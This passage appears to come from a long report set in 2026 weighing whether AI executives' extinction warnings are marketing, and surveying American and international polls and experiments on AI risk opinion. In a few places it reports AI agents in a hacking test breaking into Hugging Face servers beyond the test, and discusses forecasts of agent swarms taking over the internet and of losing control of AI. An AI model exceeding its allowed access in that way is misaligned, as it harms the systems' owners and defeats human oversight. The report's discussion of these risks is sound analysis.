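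Karpf's sharpest objection is that an evaluator based at Anthropic who does the same work as its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but governments put those supervisors there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books. His objection is a reason to give evaluators legal powers, but it isn't a reason to think the danger is imaginary.

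Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, advised the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang's financial interest in fast development is at least as clear as Amodei's in regulation. In November Amodei published a sequel that proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

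### The argument in four steps

Several writers had answered Coxon and Amodei by early October. Marx (2026) wrote in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue agents and disaster win press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat was environmental and came from the companies themselves. The news outlet Zeteo published this alongside an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who argued that the threat of extinction was real. Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risk could be real and still work as advertising, because a technology that can end civilisation "can surely handle some work emails".

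The full argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies profit when AI seems powerful.
2. Warnings of catastrophe make AI seem powerful.
3. So the companies and their staff issue these warnings for profit.
4. So listeners can discount the warnings.

Marx's title says the industry wants people to believe this "so it can fill its pockets". Serazio makes the weaker claim that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", so Coxon and Amodei could still be sincere.

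### Do warnings bring in money?

Investors do pay for powerful AI. Karpf notes that Anthropic talked of a possible market worth $30 trillion as it prepared for its listing. But that figure estimates potential spending on AI rather than its danger. Serazio studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, the companies would presumably use it in their advertisements.

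Share prices on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, provide a rough test of the claim that danger sells. The Nasdaq index fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Nvidia lost more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explained that investors were separating the companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. Investors seem to have reacted to the prospect of a slowdown rather than concluded that AI was more powerful, and therefore more valuable, than they had thought. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that gave the warnings, weren't yet listed, so the day's prices can't show how the warnings affected their value.

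Anthropic's record listing in November shows that the warnings didn't frighten investors away. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* goes further, observing that companies like Anthropic warn of danger "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars". But Anthropic also had a very successful product, and investors could have bought the shares for that alone. Swoboda and colleagues faced the same problem in explaining the boom after 2022, when funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the growth. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and made people worry.

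The public seems to have reacted badly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the AI companies were "in full panic" because they thought people disliked AI and hated data centres. This was before Coxon resigned. A message that pleases investors may also lead voters to demand restrictions, so a company has to consider that risk as well as the benefit.

Warnings about jobs are different because an employer who believes that AI can do the work of half its junior staff has an obvious reason to buy it. The columnist Parmy Olson claimed that fear had "worked brilliantly" as a sales pitch. According to Olson's *AI's Doomsday Hype Highlights the Dark Art of Marketing*, executives had already moved on from extinction to job losses and cyberattacks. The claim that danger sells therefore fits Shumer's essay much better than Hubinger's post. Nobody seems to have measured whether either kind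 of warning wins customers, though a company could find out by testing different advertisements.

### Does benefit show motive?

Even if warnings did raise money, it wouldn't follow that people gave them for that reason. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries with a dangerous product, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played the danger down. A reader who commented on Newport's *Dear AI Companies* thought that fossil fuel companies had hidden the harm they did and AI companies advertise it, both to raise their share prices. But if hiding a danger and announcing it are equally good signs of greed, an announcement can't help anyone tell a greedy company from an honest one.

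In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling the authorities about safety risks. If OpenAI had been convinced that talk of danger was good advertising, it would have had little reason to prevent it.

Critics also disagree about what Anthropic was trying to gain. Karpf wrote that the company was winning the race, so rules that locked in the current ranking would benefit it. The Daily Wire said that OpenAI's new model had pushed Anthropic into second place and that Anthropic wanted to stall its rivals. Either account could be right, but if a call for regulation looks selfish whether the company is ahead or behind, the call alone isn't evidence of selfishness.

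Cal Newport, a computer scientist, examined an Anthropic report on AI that builds its own successors. According to an excerpt in the blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*, the report seemed to call for a worldwide pause, but on a closer reading Anthropic favoured slowing down only "if it were possible" and suggested that it would have to keep up as long as less cautious developers raced ahead. Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". He is right that a warning with no consequences is easy to give, but a company that sincerely feared its rivals would reason the same way. Marks attributed the race to commercial incentives as well as to fear of less responsible developers.

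Resignations are better evidence because the people giving the warnings also give up their salaries. Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Daniel Kokotajlo risked millions of dollars of OpenAI shares, and Coxon later gave up his shares in Anthropic. None of them was free of possible self-interest, since a person who resigns can become famous or keep shares in a former employer. But greed is a poor explanation for their warnings, because each could have earned more by staying and keeping quiet.

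Some of the warnings are also older than the companies. ABC News recalled that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop machines that pursued their own objectives. Neither was selling AI products. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, according to his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry didn't invent that story, though it may have made it famous and its executives may now find it useful.

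Insiders have also raised a false alarm. In 2019, when Amodei was an executive at OpenAI, the company said that its language model GPT-2 was too easy to misuse to be released. It released the model a few months later, and Altman eventually admitted that the fears had been misplaced, according to Ratopati's *AI Companies Accused of Profiting from Fear of Technology*. Altman has since accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world. The mistake about GPT-2 is a fair reason to trust Amodei's judgment less, but it doesn't show that OpenAI made up the danger, and the company's caution delayed a product.

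### What a listener who can't check should do

A speaker's motive affects how much weight a listener should give to their word, though it can't settle whether AI is dangerous. Few people can inspect an unreleased model. Axios described the warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise" but said it was reckless to ignore people who had seen such models. Listeners who can't check a claim themselves have good reason to give less weight to a speaker who gains from being believed, just as a patient might want a second opinion from a surgeon who won't be paid for the operation. This is the most defensible version of the critics' argument, and it doesn't require proof that anyone lied.

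An executive's sales motive is a reason to discount a warning about AI, but not by itself a reason to think AI is safe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. If an executive would be equally likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the listener should stay at 2%. If the executive would be twice as likely to give it when the danger was real, the listener should move to about 4%. The listener should drop below 2% only if the executive would be more likely to give the warning when there was no danger. People who conclude that AI is safe because someone selling it called it dangerous are assuming this, usually without noticing.

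More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Their signatures, like the replies of Hubinger and Marks, are good evidence that many people inside the companies are worried. But the signatures are weaker evidence of danger than 1,100 independent assessments would be, because the signers read the same internal reports and talk to one another.

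Much of what the insiders and sceptics disagree about isn't secret. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about predictions and causes, such as how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, for example, expects countermeasures to keep up with new dangers, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, and exposing either man's finances wouldn't show which of them is right.

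Amodei's essay includes both claims supported by independent evidence and claims that rest on his own judgment. Hugging Face recorded the attack on its own servers, so readers don't have to trust anyone who sells AI to accept that OpenAI's agents broke in. The forecast that a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months is Amodei's own. Readers may reasonably discount it, and they can check it when that period ends in September 2027. Jones says there is no evidence that AI has begun to improve itself. That is too strong, because Anthropic and others have published accounts of AI speeding up their research. But these companies are describing their own work, so outsiders have reason to ask for more evidence.

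Academics with no AI company to promote expressed mixed views at a September briefing, described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded a Spanish AI research institute, said, "There is marketing, there is distraction," and accused the companies of trying to shirk responsibility. Senén Barro, who directs another institute, saw no basis for claiming that the world was on the brink of an existential risk, but thought people clearly needed to worry about cybersecurity and the lack of rules. Nuria Oliver warned that today's systems can behave dangerously in ways nobody foresees. Barro added that university research had fallen behind because it lacked public money, and that the companies' secrecy made it hard to monitor them. If so, few independent academics can check the companies' warnings.

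Suspicion of the companies is therefore a reason to demand access to their models. Jones, who thinks the industry has raised false alarms for years, still calls the threat of AI-made bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure "very real" and wants information the public can verify. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* goes further, citing the companies' own warnings as a reason to take the technology away from them.

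### Extinction talk and present harms

Some critics care less about why insiders warn of extinction than about how the warnings affect governments. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated the criticism from 2023 that such warnings are a distraction, and thought it applied whatever the executives believed. Lennard found the timing suspicious, because the September warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms.

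AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* gives a European example. A 2021 European Commission document on AI risks never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement that AI executives had signed in May, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. This shows that the statement changed how a powerful politician talked, but not that she would have done more about biased algorithms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Companies were also lobbying against strict rules for other reasons.

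Swoboda and colleagues looked at what governments did. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller ones. Britain's AI summit did concentrate on extinction, but Swoboda and colleagues think that is natural at an international meeting, much as climate summits spend more time on global warming than on local air pollution. They concede that some trade-off is possible, since a regulator who spends a day on one problem can't spend it on another. Whether extinction stories make individual readers care less about present harms is a separate question that experiments would have to answer.

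In 2026 American politicians dealt with both kinds of danger in the same months. In the first quarter, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion, according to Lichtenberg. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict such projects over the summer. The Daily Wire quoted a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who called for AI regulation after Coxon's posts. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own fears when he promised a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, called in one video for a pause and for redistributing the companies' profits.

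## What Americans and others say about AI risk

Insiders' warnings filled the news in September 2026, and several pollsters asked Americans how worried they were. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, 18 days after Amodei's essay. It found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

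Quinnipiac University Poll's interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers. For a similar release in March, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they reached 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points, which means that chance alone will rarely push a figure further than that from what a survey of every adult would find.

The survival question asked only how concerned people were that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both honestly say they were somewhat concerned. The 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people feel real alarm.

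Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Quinnipiac also asked Americans which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. More chose humans using AI (52%) than autonomous agents (33%), while 12% had no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. But respondents had to pick one, and many of the 52% may fear rogue agents as well. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The breach fits both of Quinnipiac's answers, since people set the hacking test and the agents went beyond it.

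Extinction and rogue agents are remote from most people's lives. When asked in the poll about AI's effect on their day-to-day lives, 53% expected more harm than good, 34% expected more good than harm, and 13% had no opinion.

The poll also asked which of four statements about what American AI companies should do came closest to people's own thinking. Thirty per cent said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said companies should slow down, so 77% wanted companies to at least slow down. The remaining 23% picked one of the other two statements or gave no answer.

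### How answer options change the results

Fox News warns beneath its polls that "question wording and order can influence results". The effect can be much larger than the margin of error.

Support for a pause in AI development may depend on the options a poll offers. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, also from September, in which 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough that development should pause outright. The alternative was that companies should keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. People who want AI companies to be more careful may well choose the pause if they have to pick between those two. Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later also offered "slow down", which was the most popular answer, and the share who chose to stop was 18 points lower than the share who backed a pause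 in Politico's poll. Campaigners on either side could therefore cite one of these polls accurately.

Questions about harm and good vary even more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly series with Bentley University, let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, also had a middle answer.

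| Survey | Subject of the question | More harm, or negative | More good, or positive | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | People's day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% | 11% no opinion |
| Gallup, 2026 | AI's overall effect | 39% | 9% | 52% equal |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | The United States over the next ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% equal, 8% not sure |

Over half of Gallup's respondents took the middle answer, so an AI company could truthfully say that 61% of Americans don't think AI does more harm than good, and a critic could truthfully say that only 9% think it does more good than harm. The three questions also have different subjects, which must explain some of the gap. But *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from April that did ask about people's daily lives. Asked whether AI hurts or helps,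 voters leaned towards "hurts" by only 5 points, compared with 21 in Quinnipiac's poll a month earlier. Fox asked what AI does now and Quinnipiac asked what it will do, so people may think that most of the harm is still to come.

Most Democrats and Republicans are worried about AI, but Democrats are more likely to be very worried, a difference that pollsters and journalists can obscure by adding answers together. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, said in the spring that "concern about AI is bipartisan". In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, which supports his claim. But 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters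 saw at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity.

Landymore's headline called the majority "terrified", but Politico had asked how likely a catastrophe was, not how frightened people were. "Moderate" could also mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. 17% were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, while 22% saw very little risk or none. Another question found that 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. People who read the comments under those warnings might expect a much higher share.

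### Young adults and anger

Opinion of AI has become more negative, but not steadily or equally among all groups. In Gallup's series, the share who said that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which was close to its 2023 level of 40% after two lower years. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, the share was 30% in 2023, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Since the national figure was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, older adults as a group must have become slightly less negative.

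Worry about jobs seems to be a large part of the reason. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years rose from 62% to 75% in one year. In March, Quinnipiac found that Gen Z (which it defined as people born between 1997 and 2008) was the generation most pessimistic about jobs, with 81% expecting fewer of them. But when Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI in general, Gen Z was no more worried than their grandparents' generation.

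Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026, and half said they were worried. Anger may matter more than worry in politics, because angry people usually want someone held responsible. The figure doesn't show whom they blame. The researchers surveyed 5,154 adults online from 5 July to 1 August, using people who had signed up to take surveys and matching them to the population by age, sex, race and region. This method is weaker than random selection, since people who join survey panels may differ from others in ways that weighting can't correct. But an 11-point rise is large, and the direction fits Gallup's results.

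In the Rutgers survey, the share of Americans confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author, called the reversal surprising.

People are using AI more and growing more negative about it. For a 2026 report, which The Next Web covered in *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Pew found that 49% used chatbots, up from roughly a third in 2024. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 40% thought it would be bad for society. According to Rutgers, 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it, almost the same share as in the whole population.

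### What the summer's incidents changed

Polls can show whether the Hugging Face breach and the insiders' warnings changed opinion only if they ask the same question before and after. In March, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about AI in general, and in September 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Because the questions differed, the lower figure in September doesn't show that people became less concerned over the summer. The share who were very concerned was 38% both times, but that is a coincidence.

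Two polls found that a clear majority of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted between 24 and 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points, put it at 64% (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The two organisations recruit people and word their questions differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Americans had become more relaxed. In AP-NORC's poll, only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

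When Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life in September, 53% expected more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. If the two samples were about the same size, a change would need to be almost five points to stand out from chance, so the two-point drop is not evidence that opinion changed. The large rise came earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March. Most of the increase that Quinnipiac measured therefore happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Coxon and Amodei gave their warnings.

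Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people twice, from 17 February to 20 March and from 16 June to 19 July. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the range of chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance could explain. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to an AI data centre in their community in March, a higher figure probably in part because Annenberg let people answer "neither" and 30% did. Most of the opponents in Quinnipiac's poll gave electricity costs or water use as a reason, so the rise in opposition can't be taken as a measure of growing fear of AI.

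Annenberg's second round ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the breach, so it can serve as a baseline for later surveys but can't measure the breach's effect on opinion. Rutgers was interviewing people when the news broke, but it compares its results with those from 2024, so the anger could have grown at any time in between.

That leaves Quinnipiac's question about daily life, which is a poor test of whether people grew more afraid of an AI takeover. Someone who began to fear one after reading about the breach might still expect a chatbot to help with the shopping list. Quinnipiac's March release had no question about human survival to compare with September's. The summer doesn't seem to have changed how people expect AI to affect their own lives, but it may have made them more afraid of losing control of AI.

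### Why people can fear extinction and still rank it last

The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranks last among people's worries about AI. This is easier to believe because the foundation works on AI safety and would presumably have preferred a different answer. The finding is consistent with 73% of Americans being concerned about human survival, since people can have that concern and still worry more about other things.

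Concern is how worried people say they are about something, and priority is how important it is to them compared with other things. Suppose a woman is very concerned that AI will take her job, leak her medical records and harm her children, and somewhat concerned that it could end humanity. Quinnipiac would count her among the 73%. If Seismic asked her to rank the four worries, she would put extinction last. If every American felt as she does, all of them would be concerned about human survival, but none would rank it first.

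In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also considered economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story. Because the poll asked about each goal separately, people could call all of them important, so the results don't show which they would give up first.

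The story includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry is losing his job. He can picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. Theusch also brought up the Terminator films and said people relate to them, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He might well tell a pollster that he was concerned about human survival, but he has a clearer idea of what losing his job would look like and sees no way to act on the larger danger.

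People may also rank a danger low because they think it unlikely or far off. Few people rank their worries by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. That method could place even a small chance of extinction above near-certain unemployment, because everyone would die, but it requires a probability that experts can't agree on.

The harms people most widely expect are familiar ones. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. People were more hopeful about medical research, with 57% expecting a positive effect in the spring survey. People can also expect a harm in general without worrying that it will affect them. In March, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make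 their own job obsolete, and 48% weren't concerned at all.

The 77% who wanted AI companies to slow down or stop may sincerely want that even if the issue is a low priority for them. They might be pleased if a government acted, yet never write to a legislator. Seismic's ranking doesn't show how AI compares with rent or health care, because everything on the list was a worry about AI. Someone who ranks extinction last could still care more about AI than about any other political issue, because of its effect on jobs.

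### Other countries and AI experts

Americans are among the more pessimistic people in the world about AI. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. Across those countries, 59% thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, but 52% said such products made them nervous.

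Nervousness and excitement about AI can rise together. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, more than anywhere else, and excitement rose by 2. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. North Americans and Europeans generally reported high nervousness and low excitement. Views on jobs differed just as widely. In the United States, 67% expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, while in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico and South Korea, more than 60% expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

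Experience at work may explain some of this. In a separate University of Melbourne survey, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. But that survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. People in Japan are also hopeful about jobs, even though they aren't among the heavy users. The Ipsos questions were about products and services, so they can't show whether Indonesians fear extinction from AI less than Americans do. They also predate the events of summer 2026 by more than a year.

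International surveys can make Americans look keen on AI, too. Ipsos and Google asked whether it mattered more to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. Advancing science was the choice of 58% of people worldwide and 53% of Americans. But Quinnipiac found that 81% of Americans put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar split when Fox News asked people to choose between a careful approach and racing ahead of China. The Ipsos and Google question weighed medical progress against protection for industries and did not mention safety. Their survey is still useful for comparing countries, because everyone got the same question,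 and the American figure was five points below the average.

The gap in opinion about AI between the American public and AI experts is wider than most gaps between countries. In Pew surveys from 2024 that Stanford HAI cites, 73% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. In forecasts that Stanford HAI collected, where the public and experts differed about what AI would be able to do, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. These forecasts suggest that the public's greater fear doesn't come from believing exaggerated claims about AI's powers. Many people evidently expect AI to be less capable than experts do, but more harmful. The experts in Pew's survey work in the field, so they know more about it and are also more likely to gain from it.

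### Whether opinions follow the media people use

The published results of these surveys aren't broken down by what people watch or read, so they can't show whether people who watch videos like Floyd's or Brown's think differently about AI risk. Annenberg came closest by asking how much people had heard, read or seen about AI. In the summer, 76% said at least a moderate amount. Annenberg didn't ask whether the information came from YouTube, television or a colleague.

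Quinnipiac asked people how much they felt they knew about AI. Among those who said a great deal, 50% were very concerned about it, and the share fell step by step to 31% among those who said hardly anything. Age doesn't explain this, because young people claim to know more but are no more concerned than most older people. Those who claimed to know a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited about AI, at 12% compared with 3%. People who follow AI closely may hold stronger opinions of both kinds.

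People can also feel informed about AI without knowing much about it. Rutgers asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. On average, they got 48% right, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily AI users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works.

A pollster could easily add a question about media, but it would be hard to tell whether the media had made people worry, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to click on a video about it. Surveying the same people again, as Annenberg did, would only partly solve this problem, because those who chose to watch might have been growing more worried anyway.

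## Experiments on what warnings and comments do to opinion

Because people choose their own media, researchers test its effects by randomly assigning what each person sees. They have done this with headlines about AI and with reader comments on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. In most of these experiments, warnings changed beliefs slightly, and hostile comments affected trust in the speaker more than belief in what the speaker said.

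### Headlines about extinction

Critics have complained since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about its present harms, and a third read about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

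Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected those ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. This correction is needed because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look true by chance.

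| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

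The headlines raised belief in a possible catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Belief that AI could cause present harms didn't fall, and in the first experiment it rose.

One result from the May experiment supports the critics. People who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though this narrowly missed significance after the correction. The effect did not reappear in the June experiment. A rough calculation from the June figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely. The June estimate is also more reliable, because 4,800 people each rated every statement, whereas in May 3,000 people each rated only one statement of each kind.

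People in the June experiment rated AI as less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and rated a catastrophe as less likely, whichever headlines they had read. This fits the Seismic Foundation's finding that existential risk ranks last among people's worries about AI. But participants in the experiment thought a catastrophe would have about the same impact as present harms if it happened. Someone who took extinction literally would hardly give it the same impact rating as biased software, so some participants may have been rating how seriously they took the idea.

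The experiments measured individual readers' opinions, so they can't show whether talk of extinction takes up legislators' time, which is the other half of the critics' complaint. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than months of news coverage.

### A public talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. Half of the 89 had jobs outside academia, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates.

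The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven probability ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and six gave a lower one.

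Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The pattern is plausible, since experts had probably heard the arguments before, but two people are far too few to show that the talk reassured experts. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just heard many new arguments might have decided that they had known less than they thought.

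In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question that didn't assume unimpeded companies. People who spend an evening on a talk with that title aren't typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched audience agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Even the newcomers had been interested enough to come, so there is little reason to expect 60% of strangers who come across a video to react as they did.

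The study also had no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates after spending an hour thinking about the question, whoever was speaking. Others might have done so out of politeness to the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The organisers could easily have improved the study by surveying a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only afterwards. Both halves would have chosen to come, so a large difference between them would have been due to the event, and nobody would have had to remember an earlier answer. People might still have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors.

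### Rude comments about nanotechnology

Online warnings usually have comments underneath. For the best-known experiment on the effect of comments, reported in *The “Nasty Effect”*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) chose nanotechnology, which most people knew little about, so that they could watch opinions form. More than 1,000 people read a balanced blog post on nanosilver, tiny particles of silver that kill bacteria but may contaminate water. Half saw polite comments beneath it and half saw rude ones, according to KPBS (2013). Both sets ranged from supportive to sceptical, as Daum explains in *Online commenters and ‘the nasty effect’*, so they differed mainly in tone.

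The rude comments led people who opposed nanotechnology to see more risk in it and people who supported it to see less, according to the summary in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*. The researchers' own centre says in *Incorporating Science Communication Research into the University Classroom* that the finding influenced the comment policy of the magazine Popular Science, which stopped taking comments.

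That was a big decision to base on one experiment. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Is there a 'nasty effect'?"), a 2020 replication at the University of Zurich, found no such effect for nanotechnology, and found one for nuclear power that depended on what people already thought. It had only 162 participants, split between the two technologies, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The original result may be right, but it is a weak basis for predicting the effect of rude comments under a video about AI, a subject on which most people now have an opinion.

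A cynical comment such as "They just want your money" could change how a viewer sees the speaker without being rude to other readers. It could do so in several ways, and researchers have tested each separately.

### Comments as a sign of what others think

A viewer who reads ten comments dismissing a warning may conclude that most viewers dismiss it. If she is unsure, she may take that as evidence against the warning and move towards the apparent majority view, even if none of the comments contains a good argument.

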